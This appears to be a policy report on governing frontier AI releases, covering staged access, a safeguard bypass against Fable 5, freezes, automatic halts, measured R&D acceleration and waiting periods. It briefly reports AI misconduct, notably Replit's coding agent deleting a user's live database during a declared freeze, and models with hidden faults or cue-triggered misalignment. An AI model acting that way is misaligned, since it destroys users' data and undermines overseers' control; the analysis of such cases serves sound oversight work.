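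Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which had fewer, only to trusted partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the staff working on the safeguards in the month before launch. The main safeguard is a set of *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that someone who got slightly past them would still get nothing dangerous.

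Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. On June 12, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to a company statement that Willison (2026) reprinted. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

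Anthropic found that much weaker models could produce the same exploit. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary coding more often. Access returned in stages. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on June 26, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1.

The case shows that a company can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours. It also shows why the groups need to exist in advance. If Anthropic had been able to separate users by nationality, it could have reduced access without cutting everyone off.

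Nobody had agreed beforehand on how serious a bypass had to be before a model should be withdrawn. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on the first measure. The proposed scale is useful for deciding how urgently to respond, but so far it has no published score at which a company would have to withdraw a model.

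Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a similar division for the November models. Fable passes many biology and cybersecurity questions to older models, and security and life-science teams can apply for fewer restrictions. A release stage can therefore limit what people may do with a model as well as how many people can use it.

### How many conversations a stage needs

Suppose a model fails badly once in every 10,000 conversations. If conversations are independent, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ of them is

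$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n.$$

If a failure occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of revealing it, so a test of that size would usually miss the problem. The chance rises to 63% after 10,000 conversations and 95% after about 30,000. More generally, it takes about $3/p$ conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs with probability $p$ in each conversation.

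Even if no failures appear at that stage, many could still occur later. If nothing goes wrong in 30,000 conversations, overseers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 1 in 10,000. If general access brings ten million conversations a day, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 1,000 failures a day. That may be acceptable if the failures are rude answers, but it clearly isn't if they are instructions that help people hurt themselves.

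Someone also has to notice the failure. If users report only one in a hundred failures, the company needs about three million conversations for a 95% chance of receiving at least one report. Automatic monitoring can reduce that number, but only for failures it can detect.

Comparing two versions takes far more data than finding one failure. Suppose the old model fails once in 10,000 conversations and the new one fails twice. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 235,000 conversations with each version. It should fix that number in advance, or managers may stop the trial as soon as the results look good.

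A popular service could collect this much data quickly. If 1% of ten million daily conversations go to the new model, it will reach 30,000 in about seven hours. But the conversations must come from many different people. Thirty thousand conversations with 300 enthusiasts provide little evidence about a failure that affects one person in 10,000.

### Harms that a small stage can't reveal

Some harms take time to appear, however many people are in a trial. A user might become dependent on a chatbot over six months, or gradually lose a skill by letting a model do all the work. A two-week trial with a million users would miss both. A small trial that runs for a year has a better chance of catching them, but by then the company will probably have replaced the model.

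Other effects appear only when many people use the same model. If one company's purchasing agent misreads a market, that company loses money, but if thousands of companies use agents with the same flaw, they may all try to buy the same thing at once. A trial that covers 1% of users won't show what happens when everyone has the model.

Criminals may also stay out of the early stages or hide what they can do. A group of carefully chosen defenders won't include many criminals. Companies can pay experts to imitate attackers, but real attackers are more varied and have more time. A model could also behave well until a rare condition occurs, such as the coding cues that brought out misalignment in Dubiński and colleagues' models.

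These stages all depend on the company being able to withdraw a model. If it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model on their own computers. The company can delete its copy and publish a better version, but it can't make people switch. It can still release a model in stages before that point. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over about nine months, starting with the smallest, and looked for signs of misuse between releases. A company could also offer a model only through its own servers for several months before publishing the weights. Publishing them is still irreversible, so the tests before that stage need to be stricter.

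### An update that reached everyone at once

At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its online customers at once instead of in stages. The company's security software runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can stop the whole computer. The update was a small file of rules for recognising a new kind of attack. One rule relied on a twenty-first input value, but the software supplied only twenty, and trying to read the missing value crashed the computers.

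CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the file had by then disabled 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total. Many belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services. Insurance analysts at Parametrix estimated direct losses of about $5.4 billion for the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its cost at $500 million.

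Withdrawing the file didn't repair computers that had already crashed, because many of them couldn't stay running long enough to download the correction. Staff had to repair them one at a time. An AI company can restore a previous model more easily.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it treated files like this one as routine data and sent them to everyone. It had tested the rule type with a setting that accepted anything in the twenty-first position, so the missing value caused no failure in the tests.

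According to its later analysis, CrowdStrike now sends these files to successively larger groups and watches for problems before each expansion. It also lets customers choose when to receive them. The software now checks that an input exists before reading it, and the company hired two outside firms to review its code and procedures.

An AI company could make the same mistake by staging its new models but changing the standing instructions for every user at once. The comparison is weaker for detection. A crash is obvious, so releasing to a first group of a few thousand computers would have revealed the fault within minutes. A model that has become slightly more dishonest would keep working, and customers might prefer it.

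### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can review a series of changes to a medical device in advance. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, it can instead include a *predetermined change control plan* in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without applying again.

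FDA guidance for AI devices divides a plan into three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the maker intends to make, such as retraining a program on images from a new type of scanner.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test its performance and install the update. It sets the results a new version must achieve.
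- The *impact assessment* compares the benefits and risks of each change, describes how the maker will control the risks, and considers how the changes might affect one another.

Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. The plan might let the maker release a version retrained on scans from more hospitals, provided it misses no more strokes than the old version on a separate set of scans and works equally well for men and women. The maker needs to go back to the FDA if it wants the program to look for tumours as well, because that is a new medical use.

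The FDA saves review capacity by examining the method once instead of every update. The passing score is also set before anyone has seen the results. The drift budget for retraining a model could work the same way, with a regulator approving the tests, the budget and the stages of release.

General-purpose models fit the scheme less well. A stroke program does one task, and doctors can usually establish whether it was right. A chatbot might both give medical advice and write code, and its developers often don't know which new abilities a training run will produce. A plan might still cover narrower changes, such as adjusting a classifier or improving a model's Portuguese, but a new generation of models would be too open-ended.

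### When the law requires a new assessment

The European Union's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. A *substantial modification* requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment don't count as substantial.

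General-purpose models have different rules. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. For a model trained with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, that means more than $10^{25}$ operations of further training. Most fine-tuning uses far less. The training on insecure code that made GPT-4o recommend violence would have fallen far below the threshold, so the rule can miss a small change with a large effect.

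The guidelines count the original developer's later training as part of the same model's life. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks throughout that life. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also agree to update a model's safety report if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because further training or new tools have made it more capable. If the cause is a deliberate change, they have to finish updating the report before releasing the change. They also agree to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

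California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report before or when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but it requires these large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide what counts as one. This at least lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its own rule.

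New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's text closely, and it uses much the same trigger for large developers.

None of the three laws sets a minimum time between releases. A company could release a substantially modified model every week under SB 53 if it published a report each time. The laws could still slow releases because a careful report takes time, but the delay might be very small for a company that uses AI models to write most of its reports.

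### The case for releasing often

OpenAI has long argued that frequent public releases make AI safer. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 essay, Sam Altman wrote that "a gradual transition gives people, policymakers, and institutions time to understand what's happening". He wanted a "tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". On this view, a company that worked in private for years and then released a much more capable system would leave everyone else unprepared. Regular releases would let people discover faults while the models are still weak enough that the faults are survivable.

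There is good evidence that companies learn from releases. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy after its GPT-4o update went wrong, and the bypass of Fable 5 led to a better classifier and work on a shared severity scale. Both problems became clear within days. Longer private testing might not have found either, because no company can measure every kind of behaviour or try every way around its safeguards.

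But the argument depends on each step being modest, and version numbers are a poor guide to the size of a step. Claude Fable 5.2 came out exactly five months after Fable 5, with Fable 5.1 in between. From 5.1 to 5.2, the score on a simulated robotics test rose from 27.6% to 64.9%, and the score on a test of paid remote work rose from 17.9% to 41.3%. On one test of office work, the gain was less than five points. People who had adjusted to Fable 5.1 as an office assistant would have been ready for 5.2, but someone relying on 5.1's weakness in robotics would not have been.

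The time between steps also matters. Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon became generally available within nine days of each other. A developer can fix a classifier in two weeks, but a school needs at least a term to see how a model affects its pupils, and legislators usually need longer. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, a month after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Google will have released four Gemini 4 models by the time the law takes effect.

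Slower releases alone wouldn't prevent large jumps in capability, because a company could save up its improvements and release them all at once. OpenAI's argument therefore supports limiting both the size and the frequency of releases, so that each improvement is modest and people outside the company have time to respond before the next one. A company could release small fixes whenever they pass its tests, and wait several months between models that greatly change what people can do.

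Gradual release also works only if the public has access to something close to the best models. For about two months in 2026, only a few organisations could use Mythos Preview, while everyone else used weaker models. The restriction gave defenders time to repair software, but most people could learn about the new capabilities only second-hand. Anthropic's pause on general releases in November has the same drawback if its private models keep improving, because a gradual public release then gives people a misleading idea of how fast AI is changing.

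## Change freezes and automatic halts

Anthropic's pause on general releases is a *change freeze*, a period in which a company makes no changes of a stated kind. An *automatic halt* starts when a measured quantity crosses a preset threshold. Software teams have long used freezes, and stock exchanges have long used automatic halts. In both fields, people sometimes rush to act before the stop or save up changes for afterwards.

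### Freezes in software operations

Many online shops stop updating their software shortly before Black Friday and start again in the new year, because a fault would cost them most in those weeks and many of the engineers who could repair it are on holiday. Google's engineers estimated in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) that changes to live systems cause roughly 70% of outages, so a freeze should prevent many outages while it lasts. Shops usually make an exception for urgent security fixes.

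A holiday freeze starts on a fixed date, whether or not anything is wrong. Google's engineers also use a rule that depends on how well the service is working. A team agrees on a target, such as being available 99.9% of the time. The other 0.1% is its *error budget*, the amount of failure it is willing to accept. Over 30 days, that comes to

$$30 \times 24 \times 60 \times 0.001 = 43.2 \text{ minutes}.$$

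Developers can release new features while some of the budget remains. Once failures have used it up, developers may ship only urgent fixes until the service is back within its target.

Suppose the service goes down for 20 minutes on day 3 and for 30 minutes on day 12. The 50-minute total exceeds the budget, so the freeze begins on day 12. If the team counts failures over the latest 30 days, the freeze lasts until about day 33, when the first outage drops out of the count. With a target of 99.99%, the budget would be only 4.3 minutes, and the first outage alone would have started a freeze.

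An AI company could set a similar budget for its own models. It might accept five confirmed cases a month in which an internal agent used access it wasn't given, and freeze changes to its agents after the sixth. But misbehaviour is harder to notice than an outage, and can go undetected for months, as it did in OpenAI's training runs. The budget would also give staff a reason not to report borderline cases. And some failures, such as an agent copying a model's weights to an outside server, are too serious to allow even one case.

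The freeze must also apply to AI agents. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He told the agent that a freeze was in force and that it must not change anything without permission. The agent deleted his live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. Replit then began separating customers' live databases from the ones its agent works on. Removing an agent's access enforces a freeze much more reliably than telling it not to make changes.

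### Does holding changes back make software safer?

The best-known evidence on this comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group, now part of Google, that has surveyed software professionals in most years since 2014. It asks how often a team releases new code, how long a change takes to be released, how many changes cause a failure that needs repair, and how quickly the team recovers. It groups teams with similar answers.

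| Group | How often the team releases code | Changes that fail, 2019 | Changes that fail, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | Whenever it wants, often several times a day | 0–15% | 5% |
| High | Between daily and weekly | 0–15% | 20% |
| Medium | Between weekly and monthly | 0–15% | 10% |
| Low | Between monthly and every six months | 46–60% | 40% |

The teams that released least often had the highest failure rates in both years. But in 2024 the medium group released less often than the high group and also had fewer failures.

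DORA also asked who had to approve changes. *Accelerate* (2018), a book by the group's founders, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reports the results. Teams that needed outside approval, such as from a senior manager or a change board, released less often and took longer to recover from failures, but their changes failed just as often. In the 2019 survey of about 1,000 people, respondents whose organisations had heavy approval procedures were 2.6 times as likely to be in the low group. DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them together, and large batches are riskier and harder to repair.

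These surveys have serious limits. DORA recruits respondents online and through professional networks, so they aren't a random sample, and it relies on what they report about their own teams. Each survey covers one point in time, so it can't show what caused what. A company may add approvals because it has had several bad failures, and old, tangled software could make a team both slow and unreliable.

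The results also concern routine approval, not temporary freezes. The typical outside approver is probably a manager who doesn't know the code, and an evaluator with weeks of access to a new model might find much more. Most software failures are easy to notice and reverse, so it is reasonable to release quickly and fix things afterwards. The surveys are good evidence against slow approval by people who can't judge the change, but weaker evidence against careful review of a frontier model.

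The warning about batches still applies. In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in a team's use of AI was associated with a 7.2% drop in the stability of its releases. The researchers suspected that this was because AI was making batches bigger.

A freeze that stops releases but not development creates a backlog. Suppose a company makes ten changes a week and its reviewers can check twelve. If it freezes releases for six weeks and the reviewers also stop work, 60 changes will be waiting at the end. The reviewers will then need 30 weeks to catch up, because ten more changes arrive each week. If the developers stop instead and the reviewers keep working, the reviewers can clear 72 old changes during the freeze. A freeze therefore helps oversight most when it stops development and gives reviewers time to finish checking existing changes.

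### Stock market circuit breakers

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell 22.6%. US exchanges then introduced *circuit breakers*, which stop all share trading when prices fall too far in one day. (AI researchers also use "circuit breakers" for an unrelated training technique that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts producing harmful output.) Exchanges now measure the fall by comparing the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, with its previous day's close.

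| Fall from the previous close | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | The same again |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The pauses are meant to give people time to take in news, check their positions and find money to buy shares that others are rushing to sell.

In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the market fell 7%, the threshold for a halt, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. It reached the threshold about five minutes after the opening on the first two days and within seconds on the 16th. The market never fell 13% during a day, but it closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2% on those four days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended. Prices kept falling after some of them, though, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without a halt.

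China's experience was much worse. Its trading-halt rules took effect on January 4, 2016, and were based on moves in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies. A 5% move stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On the first day, the index fell 5% shortly after 1 p.m. After trading resumed, the loss reached 7% in about six minutes. On January 7, the market closed after less than 15 minutes of actual trading. Regulators suspended the rules that evening, after four trading days.

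The two thresholds were probably too close together. After the first halt, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day, so anyone who might want to sell had a reason to do it immediately. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model how traders might trade earlier and so make a halt more likely. Hui Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024).

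Evidence from real markets is mixed. In October 1997, the only time US exchanges used their circuit breakers before 2020, the Dow took about five hours to fall 350 points. After a 30-minute halt, it fell another 200 points in about 24 minutes and the market closed early. That fits the magnet effect, though there may also have been more bad news. A 2003 study of Taiwan's daily price limits on single shares found that prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of a similar effect near the lower limit. The working group on March 2020 didn't find a significant magnet effect in the US halts. The US thresholds were further apart than in 1997, so after the first halt, traders had less reason to fear a second.

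AI developers could rush too. If a company knows that a freeze on large training runs starts on March 1, it has a strong reason to start its biggest run in February, even if its safety team isn't ready. If a halt applies once models reach a certain capability, companies that are nearly there may cut testing short to release one more model. A government could reduce the rush by applying the freeze to runs already under way. It could also introduce a milder step, such as extra review, well before the full halt, so that companies wouldn't face all the restrictions at a single threshold.

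If a halt depends on test results, an AI company may also be able to stay under the threshold without slowing down, because it decides which of its models to test, which tests to use and when to report the results. Most traders lack this option, since a single trader can barely move the S&P 500.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November 2026, but put it off until January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reprints a passage in which Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It mainly wanted to protect the new model's weights better and improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

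Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to alignment and other safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). If they spent only the six weeks on this, it would come to about 600 person-weeks of work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported the separate pause on general releases of new frontier models, which Anthropic intends to keep in place until it has better filters against misuse.

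Customers kept the models they already had, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also began testing a 14-day wait before using new frontier models for capabilities research.

The delay will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. He thinks the true effect is slightly larger. The estimate comes from a model of future AI research and is very uncertain, but it makes sense that researchers would make up most of the lost time. While the run waits, they keep finding better methods to use when it starts, and they can run other experiments with some of the spare computing power.

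The delay will still have been useful if Anthropic secures the weights properly before the new model exists, even if the model's successors arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. But the January run can include two more months of discoveries than a November run could have, so reviewers may face a bigger step.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether this was a real freeze. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Evaluators inside the company could check more directly if Anthropic showed them its original schedule and how it used its computers during the delay. Anthropic would also need to say which runs the freeze covered. Otherwise, a company could keep training under a ban on new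 runs by extending an old one.

### Using research speed to trigger a halt

Anthropic chose when to stop. An automatic halt would take that choice away from the company, but it needs a measure to track and a threshold that triggers it. One candidate measure is the speed of AI progress, because overseers are most likely to fall behind when progress suddenly accelerates.

AI companies already publish thresholds of this kind in their safety frameworks, their policies for responding as their models become more dangerous. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes Anthropic's two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the increase comes from AI automating research and not from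 more computing power or other inputs.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has a much higher threshold. One way to reach its "critical" level for self-improvement is to achieve a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI said it would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. This is close to an automatic halt, but it would come late. If "several months" means three, the company would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it had to stop. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 refers to AI causing progress to speed up substantially from historical rates, but gives no number.

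The research group Forethought has proposed acting when *software progress* doubles in pace. Software progress means gains from better algorithms and training methods, leaving out gains from using more computing power. A doubling of software progress would come before a doubling of overall progress. If $g_c$ is the yearly gain from extra training compute and $g_s$ is the gain from software, doubling $g_s$ multiplies overall progress by

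$$\frac{g_c + 2g_s}{g_c + g_s}.$$

If software and computing power contribute equally at the start, doubling software progress makes overall progress only 1.5 times as fast. Software progress would have to triple to double overall progress if the contribution from computing power didn't speed up. Cotra makes the same point and puts the necessary increase at about 2.5 to 3 times. Forethought's threshold would therefore give an earlier warning than Anthropic's, though software progress is harder to measure because it requires subtracting the effect of computing power.

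### How fast was Anthropic moving?

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic to try to measure the company's acceleration. They studied test results for released and unreleased models and data on training compute, staffing and AI use, and they interviewed about 15 employees. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work.

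METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, Anthropic makes nearly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two years at the earlier pace.

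| How METR measured the acceleration | Result |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times the earlier rate |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. METR's overall estimate was an acceleration of about two times for well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that tasks with clear answers are easier to measure than most real work.

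METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

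*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace, which was the company's own threshold. The private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, thinks the company had already met it.

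In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called the company's "early warning threshold".

Nothing here shows that Anthropic altered its estimate to avoid the threshold, but a rule's wording can matter a great deal when a result is this close. If 2.0 had triggered a compulsory halt, a difference of 0.03 would have decided whether thousands of people stopped work, even though METR's confidence interval was more than forty times as wide. A workable rule would have to specify how to treat that uncertainty. METR's figures would have triggered a halt if the rule required only a reasonable chance that progress had doubled, but not if it required 95% confidence.

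There is also the question of what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute didn't explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that *research* compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, may still have been important. He uses a model in which software progress $S$ depends on research labour $L$, human or AI, and research compute $C$:

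$$S \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}.$$

If AI makes researchers $K$ times as productive, they have $K$ times as many ideas to test, and the company has good reason to give them $K$ times as much computing power. Progress then speeds up by a factor of $K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K$. On a logarithmic scale, about 55% of that increase comes from AI's labour and 45% from the extra computing power. If this split applies to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credited to AI, the labour accounts for only 44% of the acceleration and the computing power for 36%.

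The reply depends on Anthropic having expanded its research compute about as much as would be optimal under the model. If each extra unit of compute became much more expensive, Anthropic would have expanded less, and AI's share would be higher. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, notes that by Tadepalli's figures, AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of another unit rose about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute. Data on Anthropic's spending on research compute would help settle this.

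Another explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused that. Anthropic's speedup came about a year later and was about the same size, so it may have come from the same training method. In that case the pace would have risen once and then stayed steady, whereas self-improvement could make it keep rising. It is hard to tell which happened from a single year of benchmark scores.

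Either explanation could prevent a halt if the rule requires AI to be the cause, as the second part of Anthropic's threshold does. But overseers have twice as much progress to review regardless of the cause. To protect review time, it would make more sense to halt based on speed alone and investigate the cause during the halt. The cause matters more when deciding how long the halt should last, because an acceleration that feeds on itself is likely to get worse.

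Other measures could trigger a halt more directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. The oversight measure is closest to what a rate limit is meant to protect. A company could, for example, stop adding new agents if people or monitoring software had examined less than a set share of the riskiest actions that week. Staff would know within days that they were falling behind, while METR needed about a year of benchmark scores to estimate an acceleration. But the company could improve the figure by checking each action less carefully, so someone would also have to test the quality of the checks.

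### Who decides when to restart

A 15-minute market halt ends automatically. This works because the halt is meant to give people a moment to think, and because everyone knows when they can trade again. A software team that has used up its error budget usually has to wait until measured failures fall back within the target. In an example policy published by Google's engineers, the company's chief technology officer settles disputes about the calculation.

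Anthropic decides for itself when its pretraining delay ends. Amodei said the company could delay further "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). That is better than restarting on a fixed date regardless of what has happened. But an outsider couldn't apply "satisfied" as a test, and the people who have to be satisfied also run a company whose rivals are still training models.

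In his outline for legislation, Amodei proposed letting the government block training, internal deployment, and commercial releases when the risk to the public is unacceptable. He wanted a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, because he trusts it more than he trusts companies to weigh the risks of their own work. But he doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped.

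Some restart conditions could still be fairly concrete. Before a delayed training run begins, an outside team could try to steal a decoy file stored with the same protection as the weights. Evaluators inside the company could confirm that staff had investigated every serious alert from the previous model. Whoever triggered the halt could publish these conditions on the first day of the halt, before anyone knew whether the company would meet them.

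Companies need a separate limit on changes for the first weeks after a freeze ends. When Chinese stock trading resumed after a 15-minute halt, investors sold so quickly that the market closed again within minutes. A company with two months of saved-up changes could release a few at a time and review the results before releasing more.

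## Waiting periods before a new model helps build the next

A *waiting period*, unlike a one-time change freeze, would apply every time a developer finishes a new frontier model. For a fixed number of days, the developer could test the model but couldn't use it to help build the next one. Research would continue with older models. Some authors call this a deployment lag.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that safety tests timed for the public release come too late, since internal use may already pose unacceptable risks of misuse or misalignment. AI research is an especially sensitive internal use because a model with a hidden fault could pass it on by writing training data or code for its successor.

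### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's experiment

In a passage that Lifland reprints, Amodei's November outline for legislation proposes a wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before a company could use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could later make the wait much longer. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the outline's rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier.

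Amodei wanted to draw a line somewhere between routine coding help and models that build their successors with no person involved. He thinks full automation of this kind would be dangerous for any company to attempt. A waiting period avoids having to decide how much automation is too much, because a new model can do none of the research until its wait ends and any amount afterward.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei's comparison, "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) Control rods absorb neutrons in a nuclear reactor, which slows the chain reaction without necessarily stopping it.

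Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Parekh reports that the new model may still do safety and security work, and that Amodei describes this and Anthropic's other voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The security exception has some practical value, since Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and its models found many of them.

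The two versions also differ in which models they cover. "Advances the frontier" could mean beating Anthropic's previous best model or beating every other company's. On the second reading, Anthropic could skip the wait whenever a rival had a better model.

### Filing a fingerprint with an auditor

A more detailed version came out almost three weeks before Amodei's essay, from annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. It would work like this:

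1. While training a model, the developer regularly saves checkpoints. For each one it wants to use, it calculates a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the exact weights.
2. It files the hash with an auditor, which starts the clock for that checkpoint.
3. For X calendar days, staff may use the checkpoint only for safety testing.
4. After that, they may use it more widely inside the company.

Changing even one weight would produce a different hash, so a developer couldn't file a weak checkpoint early and then swap in a better one. The auditor also doesn't need a copy of the weights, so there is no extra copy to steal.

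Suppose the waiting period X is 10 days, and the developer files one checkpoint on March 1 and a better one on March 8. Staff can start using the first on March 11 and the second on March 18. Training continues during the wait, but the model staff use is always at least ten days old.

A legislature would set the length of the waiting period, starting at 10 days and possibly raising it to 90. One reason to raise it is that some problems take longer to find in more capable models. A short test may not show how a model behaves when it works in a large group of agents, spends weeks on one task, or builds up a long memory.

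The waiting period applies to a whole family of models as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer that says a family isn't covered and later finds that it is would face a penalty, which the proposal doesn't specify. Models below a minimum capability level are exempt, so that the rule doesn't catch large numbers of harmless models.

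**Emergencies.** The auditor can let a developer use one named checkpoint early, but only to respond to a specific incident. For example, the developer might have just finished a corrected model that could counter a harmful one already causing damage. A standards body or the legislature would then have to confirm or revoke the permission within a set time.

**Training.** The developer may keep training a checkpoint while it waits. The proposal rejects a stricter rule that would also delay the next checkpoint, for two reasons. If every checkpoint submitted for testing stopped the training run, developers would submit fewer of them. Each stop could also make the next model differ more from the last, as a freeze can. Because training may continue, the waiting period gives no protection against harm during the training itself.

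| | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's experiment | annawang's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days | 10 days at first, perhaps rising to 90 |
| Who can lengthen it | A government-approved agency | Anthropic | The legislature |
| What it forbids | Using the model to improve future frontier models | Using the model for research to improve future models | All internal use except safety testing |

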